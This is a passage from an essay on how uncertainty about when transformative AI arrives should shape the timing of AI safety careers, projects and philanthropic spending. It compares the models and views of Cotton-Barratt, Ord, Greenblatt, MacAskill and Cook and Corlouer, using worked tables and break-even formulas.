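| Foresight | 0.5 | 3 | The five estimates from 2015 |
| Value of a unit, given total work | 1.6 | 15 | A large late surge of effort; growth of 40% a year without one |
| How far work can change the risk | 0.05 | 11 | Risks of 99% and 70% for the pessimist; 30% and 2% for the optimist |
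| Value of the future after success | 0.65 | 0.78 | Forethought's two estimates for 2027 and 2035 |

The level of risk has by far the widest range, but neither calculation includes it as a separate input. Cotton-Barratt assumes in his models that doubling the work helps equally in both periods (apart from a small correction in his appendix), and Levin bases his leverage factors on neglect and precision. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster can therefore accept every number in either calculation and still be right to aim at the late period. If a planner puts the risk between 20% and 80% in both periods, the level of risk changes the answer by a factor of less than two, and the choice depends mostly on probability and total work.

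The inputs that matter most are among the hardest to measure. Nobody can observe how often civilisations survive the arrival of advanced AI. Tests of current models give some evidence about how dangerous the next ones will be, but much less about models in 2035. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive do get tested, though slowly, so a planner can give more weight to forecasters who have done well so far.

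Past work would be the easiest to measure. Within a few weeks, somebody could sample recent grants and papers, judge which arrival dates each one would help with, and produce a better figure for Cotton-Barratt's growth model than five researchers could guess in 2015. Future work needs a forecast, although an annual count of the field would at least show whether growth was nearer 20% or 40%. For foresight, a researcher could check how much of the work that came out of the 2017 AI safety agendas people still use today, nine years later. That share would be a fair first estimate of how much of today's work for 2035 will be used then, though probably too high if AI changes faster in the next nine years than in the last nine.

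Coefficient Giving could also repeat its 2024 survey and ask the question that Levin needed, though this would measure opinion rather than leverage. Many decisions don't need a precise figure. The person choosing whether to take the degree only has to know whether the early leverage factor is above a threshold of somewhere between 0.75 and 2.6. If they are confident that the factor is at least 3, they don't need to know whether it is 3 or 10.

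## Dividing the work between people, funders and periods

Two people with the same forecast should aim at different periods if their abilities suit different dates. Suppose both give a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2029 and a 70% chance that it arrives later. One is an engineer who works on safety at a leading AI company. She might do ten units of good if it arrives early and two if it arrives late, because rivals may have overtaken her company by then. The other is a first-year student who might do half a unit if it arrives early and three if it arrives late. Multiplying these invented figures by the probabilities gives the engineer an expected 3.0 units from aiming early and 1.4 from aiming late, and the student 0.15 and 2.1.

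The engineer should switch to the late period only if the chance of an early arrival falls below 17%, and the student should switch to the early one only if it rises above 86%. Most changes in the forecast should therefore not affect either plan. People who could do about as much good in either period are the ones who should change their plans when the forecast changes.

### What each group can do in two years and in ten

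| Group | Within two years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at AI developers | Change how their company tests, monitors and releases the models it is building now | Hard to say, since another company or a government may run the leading project |
| Policy workers | Advise people already in office and help officials apply existing laws | Help allies rise from junior to senior office, and build up safety work in countries that may lead by then, such as China |
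| Students | Finish a course or start a first job | Lead a team and train others |
| Funders | Enlarge existing organisations and pay for work with a fixed date, such as an election | Found organisations and research fields, and perhaps hire AI researchers in large numbers |

Policy workers can do useful work in either period, but the best task depends on the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to match the timing of each response to its domain. It also warns that many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect.

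Some students can accomplish a lot within two years. A manager at Coefficient Giving says in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that its generalist roles often suit people straight out of university. He names four colleagues hired early in their careers who directed large sums and helped set their team's strategy within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, and the manager added that he can hire only a limited number of beginners without more experienced people to manage them. A student who gets such an offer has good reason to prioritise early periods, but most students won't get one.

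Small donors also have some opportunities that large foundations lack. *We need unhobbled donors*, by someone who works in AI safety communications and policy, points out that US law caps direct gifts to a political campaign at $7,000 per donor, so the number of donors matters more than their wealth. Money for lobbying is scarce because donors can't deduct it from their taxes. An evaluator such as METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without compromising its independence, but can take money from an unconnected individual. Elections have fixed dates, so a donor who wants to influence the next one can't wait for a better forecast.

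### Taylor and MacAskill's advice

In their January 2026 Forethought paper, Taylor and MacAskill give different advice to people who can work on takeover risk, to funders, and to people who want to improve the future after takeover has been avoided.

Taylor and MacAskill advise researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately to focus on the early period. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, the field will probably run short of capable people before it runs short of money, so a person who is ready now is unusually valuable. Given the paper's estimates of the future's value, the early period is the better choice for such a person if they can reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, which Taylor and MacAskill think is plausible.

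Funders should focus on periods closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are easier to spend well with time to scale up gradually and perhaps to pay for research by AI systems that people still control.

People who want to improve the future should tentatively focus on later dates, such as 2045, because an AI takeover would make their work worthless and is less likely on longer timelines.

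The advice to funders seems right for the largest ones, which have to find uses for billions. But somebody with $50,000 to give can pay a researcher for several months, starting now, so her position is closer to the researcher's than to a large foundation's.

Large funders also have to consider what they invest in. Forethought notes that shares in today's leading AI companies are a better investment if timelines are short, since on longer timelines those companies may lose their lead or their value may crash. A foundation that aims at 2035 but holds mostly AI shares will therefore have the most money if timelines are short, when it can spend the least, and may have little in the scenario it planned for. It could reduce this problem by selling some of the shares now.

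### Is the field aiming too early?

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more to hedge against an early arrival. There is some support for this even among funders close to effective altruism. In *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, a grantmaker for meat alternatives writes that funders outside the field of catastrophic risk are not acting as if they had taken an early arrival into account.

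But Ord believes that people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field does. He suspects that they undervalue work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, building a movement or training students. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

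Ord chose these examples from among the successes, so they show how much a long project can achieve but not how often one succeeds.

Ord allows five years for another book, including time to find a publisher, wait for publication and then give it a year or more to influence readers. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at 1 in 5, which leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

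That figure compares the book with the same book in a world without AI. To decide whether to write it, Ord also has to compare it with what he could do sooner. He recognises this, and says that the neglect of direct work today can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

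The comparison can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before the book has had its effect. A quick project does *L* units of good if AI arrives that early and *t* units if it arrives later. The book does nothing in the first case and *B* units in the second. The two options are equal when

*B* = *t* + *Lp* / (1 − *p*)

The table gives the value of *B* at which the book is as good as the quick project.

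| Good done by the quick project | If the book has a 20% chance of being too late | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit early, 1 late | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 units early, 1 late | 1.75 | 4 |
| 3 units early, 0.5 late | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 6 units early, 1 late | 2.5 | 7 |

The 20% is Ord's estimate, and the 50% is the chance Greenblatt gives to fully automated AI research within five years. In the second row, the book has to be 1.75 times as good as the quick project under Ord's estimate, but four times as good under Greenblatt's.

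Greenblatt agrees with much of what Ord says but thinks that most people should focus on short timelines. He thinks work on short timelines has more leverage because that period is more neglected, easier to target and riskier. He also thinks people reason better about near events. He expects work aimed at the early period to transfer well to the late one, while work aimed at the late period tends in practice to transfer less well to the early one. He is most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the work should go to improving the future after takeover has been avoided, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain.

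In the table, the probability matters more than the leverage. With a 20% chance of being too late, tripling the quick project's early value raises the break-even point from 1.25 to 1.75. Replacing Ord's probability with Greenblatt's then raises it from 1.75 to 4. Their probabilities differ partly because they refer to different milestones, and AI research may be fully automated some time before AI can take over. An author who thinks readers could still change the outcome after the first milestone but before the second should use a probability between 20% and 50%.

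Their conclusions may also be compatible. Greenblatt says where *most* people should aim, while Ord says the field may have gone too far in that direction. If the right share for the early period were 60% and the actual share were 85%, both would be right.

Another commenter on Ord's essay doubts that the field is hedging well. Much research on problems other than alignment assumes that somebody will have time to solve them, and the commenter had seen almost no reports on how this would happen if AI arrived soon. Pausing AI may be the best answer, but the commenter thinks too few people work on gaining time. If the commenter is right, many projects started in response to short timelines will do little good unless timelines turn out to be long.

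To check whether Ord is right about the balance, someone would have to count the field's work by when it can have an effect. For each project in a sample, they could ask who is supposed to act on the results and by what date. That would also test the commenter's claim, since a paper on AI-assisted coups may be about an early danger but have no reader who could act before 2029.

Greenblatt's claim about transfer needs a different test. A researcher could compare projects from 2021 to 2023 that people justified by an arrival before 2027 with projects from the same years that people justified by a later arrival. If transfer is as good as Greenblatt expects, people in 2026 should be using the first group about as much as the second. The sample for testing Ord's claim about long projects should include books that nobody read and movements that nobody joined. If the typical successful book takes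 eight years to have an effect rather than five, its chance of being too late is higher than 1 in 5. The count of current work would take the least work of these studies and would be the best one to do first.

### A spending model from 2022

A funder has to decide how fast to spend as well as what to spend on. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision for a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk. Each year the funder divides that money between research on making AGI safe, influence over the people who build AGI, and savings.

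The model tracks three quantities:

- Money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%, and falls by whatever the funder spends.
- Research grows in proportion to spending on it raised to the power 0.3, and loses about 3% a year as it goes out of date.
- Influence grows with spending raised to the power 0.2. It halves in less than three years if the funder stops spending, and becomes more expensive as competitors arrive.

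The power of 0.3 means that spending faster buys less research for the same money. If a year's research budget buys one unit of research, doubling the budget for that year buys only 1.23 units, but spending the original amount in each of two years buys two. A funder with plenty of time would therefore spread the money out, and spending faster is worthwhile only if there is an early arrival or another reason for haste.

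Research and influence together make up the world's preparedness. The chance of success rises with preparedness along a logistic curve like the one in the earlier discussion of risk. The model then adds up, over all future years,

chance that AGI arrives in that year × chance of success at that year's preparedness × discount

The discount is 2% a year, mainly to account for other disasters that would make the work useless. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest total. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

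| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for the two cells with ranges. All their recommended spending rates are above the 1–3% a year that they thought the community was spending. Timelines make the most difference when the problem is hard, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with little time can reach the steep part of the curve only by spending fast, while one with more time can save and reach it later.

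Following the best schedule also matters much more when AI is near. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, it improves the result by 39% if the problem is of medium difficulty and the median is 2030, but by less than 2% if the problem is hard and the median is 2050.

Among the other inputs, slower growth in the funder's money favours slower spending, and a higher discount rate favours faster spending. If the funder learns of AGI's arrival six months ahead and can spend a tenth of the money in that time, the result improves by 36%. If the funder has a year's warning and can spend a fifth of the money, it improves by 56%.

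Users can set around 40 inputs to the model, and Cook spent no more than five minutes thinking about some of his own estimates. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of research that other people pay for. A reader who had built similar models found that the value of spending after a warning depended on the model's units of money, and thought the errors were serious enough to make the numbers unreliable. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning.

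Another input, the money available at the start, was soon out of date. The model starts with about $4 billion for AI risk, which Cook derived from an estimate of $32.3 billion held by donors close to effective altruism. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22. The model is now mainly useful for showing how the inputs interact, rather than for setting a funder's spending rate in 2026.

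### Later models and the case for saving

Simpler models also give very different answers. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come early. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* recommends giving away about 20% of starting wealth in the first year if the median arrival is seven years away, and less each year after that.

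The second model assumes that a donor wants to give the same amount every year until AI makes money useless. The donor would give 20% of starting wealth a year with five years left, or 10% with ten years left. A donor who thinks both equally likely gives the average, 15%, for five years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, 25% remains for the last five years, or 5% a year.

One reader objected that the model leaves out investment returns, and thought that funds specialising in AI might return 50–100% a year. The post's author, who usually assumes 5% after inflation, replied that a few excellent years are no reason to expect more of them. Over five years, money grows more than sevenfold at 50% a year and about 1.3 times at 5%, so a donor who accepted the reader's estimate would have a strong reason to wait.

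MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, where he and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers could remove the difficulty of hiring. They also consider the risks that new donors will crowd out the savers' money or that the savers' values will change. They think the argument is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real-world results, which AI labour can't speed up.

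Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill, in a draft, suggested a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. It argues that organisations need years to grow, that donors learn by giving, and that people should spend while they still have some control over AI. It also points out that most future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow as fast as that of a donor who saves. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until everybody's money has grown tenfold, the resulting $10 billion will be 1% of the $1 trillion a year that others could give.

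If impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, giving now is then 50 times as good as waiting. That estimate is too high for AI safety, because new donors will support many other causes. If 5% of the trillion goes to AI safety, a donor who waits supplies about a fifth of the funding instead of 1%, and giving now is 2.5 times as good.

Savings have the advantage of not being tied to a date, though neither side of this argument stresses it. Money a donor keeps in 2026 can pay for work in 2028 or 2035, whichever turns out to matter, as long as the donor can spend it quickly enough. Both sides accept that grants that help donors spend well later are among the best to make now. They disagree mainly about how many of today's opportunities do this, and Manifund thinks most do.

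*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a related model of when an AI company should use a 12-month lead to pause development and do safety research. It suggests that starting the pause later is better only if both stronger AI would make the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have lost its value by the time people needed it. The model is about a company's computing power, but a donor could apply the same test. If a grant made today would still be useful in 2030, the prospect of better AI researchers is a weaker reason to delay it.

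### What funders were doing in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving has chosen to speed up its grantmaking. It reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The head of this work now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but thinks most of the grants are worth making even if it takes a long time to arrive.

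According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Claire Zabel*, its team for short timelines also carries out its own new projects, while its other AI teams hedge across dates. This division is close to the one Ord recommends, although the number of staff in each team wouldn't show how the money is divided. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* quotes a 1965 remark that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

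Other large funders seem to be spending more slowly. In spring 2026, *We need unhobbled donors* noted that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion without saying when it would spend the money. The same post says that the Future of Life Institute reportedly holds several hundred million dollars and paid out about $30 million in 2025. If it holds $300 million, it paid out about 10% that year, which matches the 2022 model's recommended annual rate for medium difficulty and a median arrival of 2050.

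### Changing the plan as years pass

*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* advises donors to recalculate before each gift. For example, a donor might give 15% of their starting wealth each year because they think AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. After two years, 70% is left. If new evidence then convinces the donor that AI is eight years away, the next gift should fall to just under 9% of starting wealth, but if the evidence points to three years, the gift should rise to 23%.

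People choosing projects can set similar thresholds. If a quick project would do three units of good should AI arrive within five years and one unit should it arrive later, the formula used for the book can be applied to a five-year project. A five-year project that would do three times as much good as the quick one in the late case is worth starting only if the chance of arrival within five years is below 40%. If it would do only twice as much good, the chance must be below 25%. A person at 40% who then sees a sign that is twice as likely if AI is coming late as if it is coming early should lower the estimate to 25%, and could then reasonably start projects that were not worth starting before.

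Several signs would justify moving effort towards later periods:

- METR repeats its study at Anthropic and finds that the speed-up has stopped growing.
- Mid-2028 passes and AI companies still need their human software engineers.
- AI companies lose revenue and cancel data centres.
- Governments agree on a slowdown that each can check the others are keeping.

How much a plan should change after a year without top-expert AI depends on the forecast behind the plan. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecast gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028, so somebody who adopted it should change plans considerably if no such AI exists by the end of 2027. Somebody who shares Ord's forecast would have expected that outcome and has less reason to change plans.

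When the signs come, the people who could do about as much good in either period should switch first. Funders can switch as their grants end. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research lasts two years and its latest grant to Epoch AI lasts three, so it can reconsider both before 2030 without ending either early.

Some projects have to start before the signs appear. The next table assumes that a new project takes as long as Ord's examples took to reach their present size. The eight-year figure for a political career is a guess.

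| Project | Years needed | Latest start for 2035 | Latest start for 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book | 5 | 2030 | 2040 |
| A politician's rise from junior to senior office | 8 | 2027 | 2037 |
| A research field as large as AI governance | 10 | 2025 | 2035 |
| A movement as large as Giving What We Can | 17 | 2018 | 2028 |

If clear signs don't come until January 2029, only the book can still be ready for 2035. Donors who want allies in senior office by then have to support junior candidates in the next year or so, while a short timeline still looks quite likely. A research field started now would already be late, but it could still be useful in 2035 at a smaller size, as AI governance was before it had hundreds of practitioners. An AI safety community in China belongs in the same group, because Forethought expects it to take a long time to build and to matter more if AI arrives late. None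 of these projects needs most of the people or money in AI risk at the start, but each needs someone who won't abandon it when forecasts shorten.

A written list of triggers makes it harder to ignore a sign or overreact to one. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* was inspired by a post urging people to prepare a "Feb 2020 checklist" for AI policy. A funder might write that if METR's next estimate for Anthropic is above three times, it will make no new five-year grants for six months except to projects that can't start later. If the estimate is below one and a half, it will double its training programme. The funder can debate those numbers now, before anyone knows which of its grantees they would hurt.
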